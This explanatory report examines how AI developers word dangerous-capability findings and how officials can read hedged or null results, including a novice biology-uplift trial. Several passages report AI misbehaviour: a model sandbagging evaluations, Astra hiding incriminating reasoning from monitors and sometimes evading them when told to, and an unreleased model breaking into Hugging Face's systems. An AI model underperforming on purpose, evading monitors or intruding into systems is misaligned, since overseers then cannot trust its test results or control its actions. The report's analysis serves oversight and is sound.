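# How AI developers word disclosures of dangerous capabilities, and how officials read them

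## What do AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities, and who reads it?

A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion about whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm, or could cause it without human direction. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, test for these abilities and publish part of what they learn. They also publish accounts of incidents in which a model did damage or got into a computer system without permission. Government agencies, legislators, customers and journalists rarely see the tests themselves and rely on what the companies publish, so their understanding of the risks depends heavily on how the companies word it.

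Most of the testing concerns four dangers. A model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. It might automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers much faster. And its developer might lose control of it, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's definition of the risks includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident.

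### From a test to a published sentence

A safety framework is a developer's written policy saying which capabilities trigger which protections. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development.

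The weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available help. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline matters because a developer that compared its new model with rival models already on sale could report almost no uplift from a very dangerous system. Anthropic allows itself to make arguments of that kind, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

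Anthropic uses a different measure for automated research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI makes two years' progress in one and automation is a plausible reason. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two years' progress in one would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

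Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by which steps. They cannot test the harm itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for those steps and decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that the model has crossed it. For example, a model that fails a test of laboratory technique is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through the work, but even a model with a perfect score may coach poorly.

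A low score can understate what a model can do, because the same model may do better with better tools or prompts. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model without the public version's cyber guardrails. The model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and the institute also stressed that this showed only its minimum capability.

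OpenAI's staff then weigh the scores alongside outside experts' views and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), and reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment". A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards. Sometimes OpenAI makes a precautionary classification, treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. In every case, the published statement gives the company's judgment of mixed evidence about its own product.

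OpenAI concluded that the two GPT-6.2 models it launched in November 2026 both reach Critical in cybersecurity, a verdict that has to summarize mixed test results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got code of its choosing to run in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, against 31.5% for its predecessor. No model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the fifteen hardest challenges went unsolved. Someone who heard only about the unsolved challenges would probably have guessed a lower rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does at least use headings to separate tests that bear on a threshold from "additional informational assessments".

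Anthropic publishes more of the reasoning behind its verdicts, but not consistently. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same verdict, partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. The corresponding passage does not repeat the hedge, so someone who read only the second card would not learn of the earlier uncertainty.

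### The documents and their readers

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Staff, who must apply it; regulators and the public | Whether a model may go ahead, and with which protections |
| System card | The developer, at release, sometimes with outside testers | Anyone who chooses to | Whether to buy a model, restrict it or prepare defences against it |
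| Risk report | The developer's internal experts | Executives and directors; the public, in redacted form | Whether the developer should go on building and deploying |
| Incident report | The developer, or outside investigators | Victims, the public, and authorities where the law requires it | Containment, repair, investigation, enforcement |
| Vulnerability notification | Whoever found the flaw | The owner or maintainer of the system | How to fix the flaw, and how fast |
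| Statutory report | The developer | The authority that the law names; often the public | Whether the developer complies, and whether to step in |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It covers much more than dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health advice and factual errors. Many people will learn about a card only from news stories or commentators. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), told readers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he would skip a good deal of material that has to be in the card "in case something goes wrong".

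Readers can understand the card only alongside the developer's framework, and developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. "Below the threshold" may therefore refer to different levels of danger in two cards published a year apart.

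Risk reports cover more than one model. Anthropic promises one every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after its protections and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The August report sets out its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as numbered claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report's limitations include the possibility that they are stronger than Anthropic believes. This format lets an outsider dispute a single premise, which is hard to do with a one-line verdict. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

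OpenAI produces Capabilities Reports on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it has also produced Safeguards Reports on the protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. A system card is therefore only part of the full record.

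OpenAI makes two decisions before it words an incident report for outsiders. Staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. After establishing the event's cause, scope and effects, the company analyses whether the law requires a report or whether some other outreach is advisable. An event ruled out at either stage may never become public.

A vulnerability notification has the narrower purpose of telling a system's owner about a security flaw, normally so that the owner can fix it. OpenAI sent the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. To fix a flaw, maintainers need to know where it is and how to close it. They don't need to know whether anyone has already used it, which is the first thing an incident report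 has to cover. The label on a message therefore affects which questions the recipient thinks to ask. This matters for OpenAI's notice to the Australian government about a "security vulnerability".

Statutory reports overlap with all of these. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. The company records its assessments in a Model Report, which California's law calls a transparency report, and publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch. The duties differ from law to law, but a regulator and the public can receive the same findings in two differently worded documents.

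### Four ways to word one result

Any of these documents can lean towards transparent framing, which is meant to let outside readers judge the finding and its uncertainty for themselves, or defensive framing, which is meant mainly to limit blame, liability or alarm. Many mix the two, since the same lawyers and scientists often review the same page. "Minimising wording" is a narrower term for wording that leads a reasonable reader to think a finding is smaller, or more certainly harmless, than the writer's evidence supports, whether or not the writer intends this.

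In a hypothetical test, a developer gives 60 volunteers with basic training one day to carry out a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step of making a weapon. Thirty can use only the internet, and the other 30 can also use the model. Six people succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it, so the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. But with groups this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the model giving no help or a great deal of help.

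"Volunteers with the model did no better than those without it" is a false statement. Anyone with the data can refute it.

"Most volunteers who used the model failed" would pass a fact-check, since 18 of the 30 did, but it is misleading. It leaves out that 24 of 30 failed without the model, so a reader will conclude that the model was little use.

The statement "Twelve of 30 volunteers completed the task with the model" is incomplete, because readers can't work out the uplift without the comparison group's result. It isn't slanted, since some readers will find the number alarming and others will find it reassuring. An omission starts to become misleading when the missing fact would overturn the conclusion that most readers draw.

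A cautious and accurate version is longer: "Twice as many volunteers succeeded with the model (12 of 30) as without it (6 of 30). The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from none to more than 40 percentage points. We gave volunteers one day, but a real attacker would have longer." Readers learn from these hedges how uncertain the result is and why, and that the true effect could be large. Some readers may still come away reassured, but the wording has not misled them.

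Disclosures can also overstate the evidence. "The model doubles a beginner's chance of success" presents a result from 60 people as an established fact, and a company selling the model may not mind if readers conclude that it is powerful.

### What a developer may keep back

Developers are right to omit some details. A detailed account of how a model got past a particular defence, or of which answers helped a novice in the laboratory, would help attackers as well as regulators. Software makers also need time to repair a flaw before others hear of it. In an evaluation by an outside firm, Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One of them let a malicious app reach private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Disclosure to those responsible was still under way when Infobae reported the flaw's effect without naming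 the system, which told readers how serious the flaw was without helping them exploit it.

The same distinction applies to the invented test. The developer has good reason to hide which laboratory step the volunteers attempted, but not the figures of 12 and 6 or the one-day limit.

Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a risk report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and allows for others. Intellectual property redactions deserve the most scrutiny, because they protect the company and can remove training details that directly affect how far to trust a safety claim. As checks, Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in the public version and aim to give a brief reason, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report.

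Outside review is a weaker check for now. Anthropic commits to it only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would keep public readers from meaningfully assessing the company's conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times. In its September 2026 system cards, Anthropic judged both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to be well short of replacing its researchers and reported no doubling of progress, so its commitment doesn't require an outside review for either model.

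## What does a developer mean by "cannot rule out" or "as a precaution"?

After testing a model against a capability threshold, a developer can make one of three claims. "Crossed" means the evidence shows that the model is over the threshold, and "ruled out" means the evidence shows that it is under. "Unproven" means only that nobody has shown that the model is over, so it could be on either side. Readers can easily mistake "unproven" for "ruled out" because a developer can word both as "we did not find that the model reaches the threshold".

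Suppose a developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold only when it is at least 95% sure, and rules out a crossing only when it puts the chance below 5%. Whether the chance is 10% or 90%, the developer can truthfully write both "we have no definitive evidence that the model has crossed" and "we cannot rule out that it has". The first sounds reassuring and the second alarming, although they describe the same state of knowledge. A reader can't tell from either whether the chance is closer to 10% or 90%.

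In practice, a precautionary classification changes who has the burden of proof. If a developer adds protections only after someone has shown that the model crossed the threshold, the burden is on the people worried about the model. A precautionary classification shifts it to the developer, which has to keep the protections until it can show that the model is under the threshold. Saying "cannot rule out" shifts the burden only if the developer also commits to act on the doubt.

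| Wording | Claim about the model | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets" or "reaches" the threshold | Crossed | The developer accepts that someone has met it |
| "No definitive evidence" that it reaches the threshold | Unproven | Whoever wants protections, unless the developer adds them as a precaution |
| "Cannot rule out" that it reaches the threshold | Unproven, usually with some signs of danger | The developer, if it acts on the doubt |
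| "Treating as High" as a precaution | Unproven; the phrase describes a decision about protections | The developer, which must show the model is under before it relaxes them |
| "Does not reach" the threshold | Sounds like "ruled out", but may mean "unproven" | The developer, which should show that its tests could have detected a crossing |
| "Can rule out" the threshold | Ruled out | The developer |

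### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. The framework lists some ways the Safety Advisory Group can respond to test results, such as finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold, finding that it has not, or asking for deeper research. The listed examples don't include treating a model as High without deciding whether it is.

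OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the launch as High in biology while stating that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of seemingly minor gains can move a model past the threshold.

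The test results were mixed. On questions about repairing laboratory protocols, the model scored below the median PhD scientist's 42%. On multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts. OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw substantial potential to help graduate students with laboratory experience. They thought that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Unproven" was a fair description because the specialists' findings don't settle whether a novice would succeed.

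OpenAI applied the protections it reserves for a High model. It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons, ran a two-stage automated monitor over all of the product's traffic, and set up human review to ban people who tried to use the model for a biological attack. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor's second stage caught about 84% of the content it should have flagged. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such measures.

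OpenAI was still making a firmer claim about cybersecurity at that time and for some months afterwards. In its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI wrote that the model was very capable but "does not reach High". The company changed its wording for the successor on 5 February 2026, writing in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule this out and would treat the model as High.

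The card is unusually clear about how a test result leads to "cannot rule out". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set pass marks called "canary thresholds". Because an attacker needs all three skills, a model that fails any of the tests is below High. Passing all three shows only that the model might be High, because the tests leave out active defenders and much of the complexity of a real network.

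Every earlier model had failed at least one of the three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark that the card uses for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher, 90% against 87%, a gap of about one challenge in 34. It improved much more on simulated networks, where it completed 80% of scenarios against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular, the outside testing firm, then gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. Readers could not have inferred any of these results from the change in wording from "does not reach" to "cannot rule out".

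In the same card, OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, after GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse on two tests of research engineering. A claim like this needs evidence that the model was trying. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Deliberately wrong answers could make a model look weaker than it is, though open refusals can't, because OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

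For outside users, the February classification brought refusal training, account-level enforcement, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. Monitors also sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI's own testers found six more that completely bypassed one of the monitors, and the company decided they did not need to block the launch.

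Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next threshold, Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments, but the post gave no scores. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this a "designation", although OpenAI had not yet designated Astra as Critical.

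With the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. A significant number of those workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It attributed that pause to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra, so doubt about Critical was not the only reason for it.

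In August OpenAI had not established that Astra crossed the threshold, but by 1 September it had the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents that evidence and says, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had encountered some of them in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. During that test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

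This is strong evidence, but the verdict still involves judgment. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the post describes a browser, its engine and an operating system, so extending the result to many systems is a reasonable inference. OpenAI's plain-language version of the verdict is also weaker than the definition. It replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to step in occasionally. People who read only the plain version will think OpenAI has concluded less than it has.

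OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a monitor that can halt a task in progress, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the monitor might also stop legitimate work. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place.

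By November the company was using the plain "reach" for both GPT-6.2 models.

### Anthropic's levels and Google DeepMind's alerts

Anthropic's verdicts depend heavily on whom each threshold describes. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and a well-resourced group may already employ some. A model that halved the time such a team needed would help it significantly without replacing its experts.

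CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, doesn't describe that team either. Anthropic has to give a verdict on each definition, but neither verdict covers everything a biosecurity official would want to know. Anyone who took "CB-2 not crossed" to mean that Mythos 5 was little help to a serious weapons programme would have badly underestimated what Anthropic found. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the sentence about well-resourced actors, because a bare list of thresholds would have left that finding out.

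Anthropic also resolves doubt differently from OpenAI. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold and classified it that way, whereas OpenAI was uncertain about GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as above the relevant threshold. Two companies with the same evidence and doubts could therefore publish opposite classifications, and readers comparing their models in a table could mistake a different burden of proof for a difference in danger.

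Anthropic grades misalignment risk in words instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. A scale can show a small change that a threshold would miss. But "low" sounds reassuring on its own, and someone who read only the later rating would not learn that the risk had risen. Even someone who read both would not learn how much it had risen.

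Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", which play the same role as OpenAI's thresholds. Its "early warning" tests have a lower "alert threshold", set so that a model should reach it before the level itself. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the level. The alert threshold resembles OpenAI's canary thresholds, but OpenAI treated a model that passed its canaries as High, while Google DeepMind kept "alert reached" and "level not reached" as separate findings. Reporting them separately is informative, as long as readers don't take "level not reached" as proof that the model is safely below the level.

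### Early protection, or a way to avoid stating a belief?

Supporters of the precautionary wording point out that waiting for proof can be dangerous. Proving that a model helps novices build a biological weapon might require an experiment that nobody should run, or an actual attack. Safeguards on a harmless model take up some users' time, but failing to protect a dangerous one could lead to many deaths. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification of ChatGPT agent a "significant step" that put safety and security first.

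OpenAI's record supports this reading. It added protections for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before claiming in its documents that any of them had crossed the threshold in question. Its measures for Astra also took time and computing power. They are better evidence of sincerity than any phrase, because a company that wanted only to look careful could have published the August post and carried on without them.

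The less favourable reading is that the wording lets a developer act without ever saying what it believes. Biology is the best example. In August 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 repeated the ChatGPT agent sentence almost word for word. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Seven months after the first use of the precaution, the card did not say whether OpenAI thought its models could help a novice make a weapon. For Astra, the company settled the equivalent question in 25 days. Safety explains part of the gap, because testers can attack a browser safely in a laboratory but can't safely watch a novice make a pathogen. But a developer that sets no date or test for resolving the doubt can keep the precaution in place indefinitely.

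This wording also lets a company make different claims to different audiences. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex launched, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Altman was claiming that the model had crossed the threshold, while the system card presented this as unproven. Customers who wanted a powerful model could quote Altman, and a lawyer defending the company could quote the card.

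The press can remove the doubt even when the company does not. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) used "might raise" in its first sentence about ChatGPT agent but left "might" out of the headline.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that the promised protections exist. *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of that product's card, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that High requires. The reviewer added that the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim to have met it.

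The most serious problem concerns OpenAI's use of its own models. The framework's entry for High in cybersecurity lists protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, took this to mean that a High model would "probably" trigger them. But when OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, it added a note to the model's card calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and had no robust tests for it.

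OpenAI had therefore put the burden of proof in opposite places within one document. Doubt about hacking ability was enough to trigger protections against outside users, but doubt about autonomy was not enough to trigger protections inside the company. OpenAI's interpretation has some support, because the framework's description of the risk does mention autonomy. Still, OpenAI could not measure autonomy well, and a precautionary approach would have treated it as another ability the company could not rule out.

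OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. After another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its posts show that internal use was more dangerous than the February classification allowed for, though they don't establish that the protections OpenAI had declined to require in February would have prevented the break-in.

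OpenAI's handling of Astra raises a similar question about the Critical level. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025, and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026.

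In February, OpenAI gave "cannot rule out" as its reason for treating a model as High. In August it used the same words about Critical, the level at which its framework promised a halt, but did not say that it would treat Astra as Critical, so for 25 days outsiders could not tell whether the promise applied. OpenAI stopped much of the work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI says that it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then, and these may well have been sufficient.

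## What does "no evidence" or "no significant uplift" tell a reader?

A developer can write "We found no evidence of harm" after months of careful searching or after a quick look in the wrong place. Both are null results, meaning that a test or search did not detect the effect or event in question. How much a null result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the search was to find the harm if it existed. Statisticians call that probability sensitivity or, in an experiment, power.

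### Updating on a search that found nothing

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a reader gives probability p to the existence of some harm, and a search would catch that harm with probability s and produces no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability of harm becomes:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The chance that the harm exists, given that a search found nothing, is the chance that it exists and the search missed it, divided by the total chance of finding nothing. That total also includes the cases with no harm to find.

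Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, a prior chance of 20%. A test that catches half of the dangerous models flags 100 and passes 900. Of those 900, 100 are dangerous, so a model that passed still has about an 11% chance of being dangerous. A test that catches 95% flags 190 and passes 810, of which 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%. The developer could write "our test found no evidence that the model is dangerous" in both cases, but the remaining risk is nine times as high after the weaker test.

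The remaining risk also depends on the official's initial estimate. An official who began at 50% would still be at 33% after the weaker test. A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first misses. For an official who began at 20%, clean results from two independent tests that each catch half of the dangerous models would lower the estimate to about 6%, but if both tests miss the same models, it stays at 11%.

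### "Not significant" in a trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work of this kind. In summer 2025 the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and had to work out the methods for themselves. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

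The tasks used low-risk materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Researchers test whether a difference is statistically significant by calculating how often chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models if the models had no effect. By convention, they call the result significant if this figure, the p-value, is below 5%. Here it was 76%, because the group with models did slightly worse.

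Statistical significance measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, and by itself indicates little about the effect's size. In a trial with 100,000 people in each group, even a rise from 6.6% to 7.0% would be significant, while a small trial can easily miss a doubling. "No significant uplift" therefore misleads readers who take "significant" in its everyday sense and conclude that there was no uplift worth worrying about.

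Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them roughly a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. Using that rate, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

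A reader can put that 36% into Bayes' rule. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that models double the odds and an 80% chance that they have no effect. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hearing only that the difference was not significant should lower the 20% to about 14%. Learning that the group with models did slightly worse should lower it somewhat further.

A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant" because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. In the trial, participants with models succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) The data therefore fit anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in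 *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more participants with models had finished, their group would have come out ahead.

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so these results depend less on luck. The group with models did better on four of the five. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, with a p-value of 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 2.5%. Whether the difference was significant therefore depended on whom the researchers counted. Comparing everyone is safer, since excluding dropouts can unbalance randomly assigned groups.

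After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one calculation. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the calculation's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value is in that interval, and an 85.5% chance that models help at all on such a task. For the full core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

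### One trial, two honest headlines

A company defending its product could truthfully write the headline "AI gave novices no significant advantage in largest trial of virus-making skills", which reports the registered result but omits the trial's low statistical power. A worried critic could truthfully write "Trial can't exclude that AI more than doubles novices' success at virus-making tasks", which reports only the upper end of the uncertainty interval.

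One sentence can convey both the result and its uncertainty: "Novices with mid-2025 AI models completed the full sequence about as rarely as those with only the internet (4 of 77 versus 5 of 76), but the trial could easily have missed a doubling, and the effect on success at a typical task could range from a one-quarter drop to a 2.6-fold rise."

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported "no significant uplift" but also printed the number of finishers, so an attentive reader can see how small the numbers were. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) mentions both the null result and the modest gains in intermediate steps. It also describes a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because advice that helps someone analyse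 data on a screen may not help them keep cells alive.

The trial reassured forecasters slightly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Their median prediction was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet and 27% with models, but both groups did worse. Before the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Of those 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with AI, since the trial also showed that novices without models were less able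 than the forecasters had thought.

### Has anyone repeated it with 2026 models?

No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) still treated such a trial as future work in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial to find out why participants had failed.

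They focused on a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA and then joined them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces, yet only 12 completed the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

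Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell whether the people with the wrong pieces would have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% is a generous estimate of hands-on skill. Their main finding is that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Bad advice caused some of the failures, so the null result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a 2026 model. The result might have held for newer models if poor lab technique had caused nearly all the failures.

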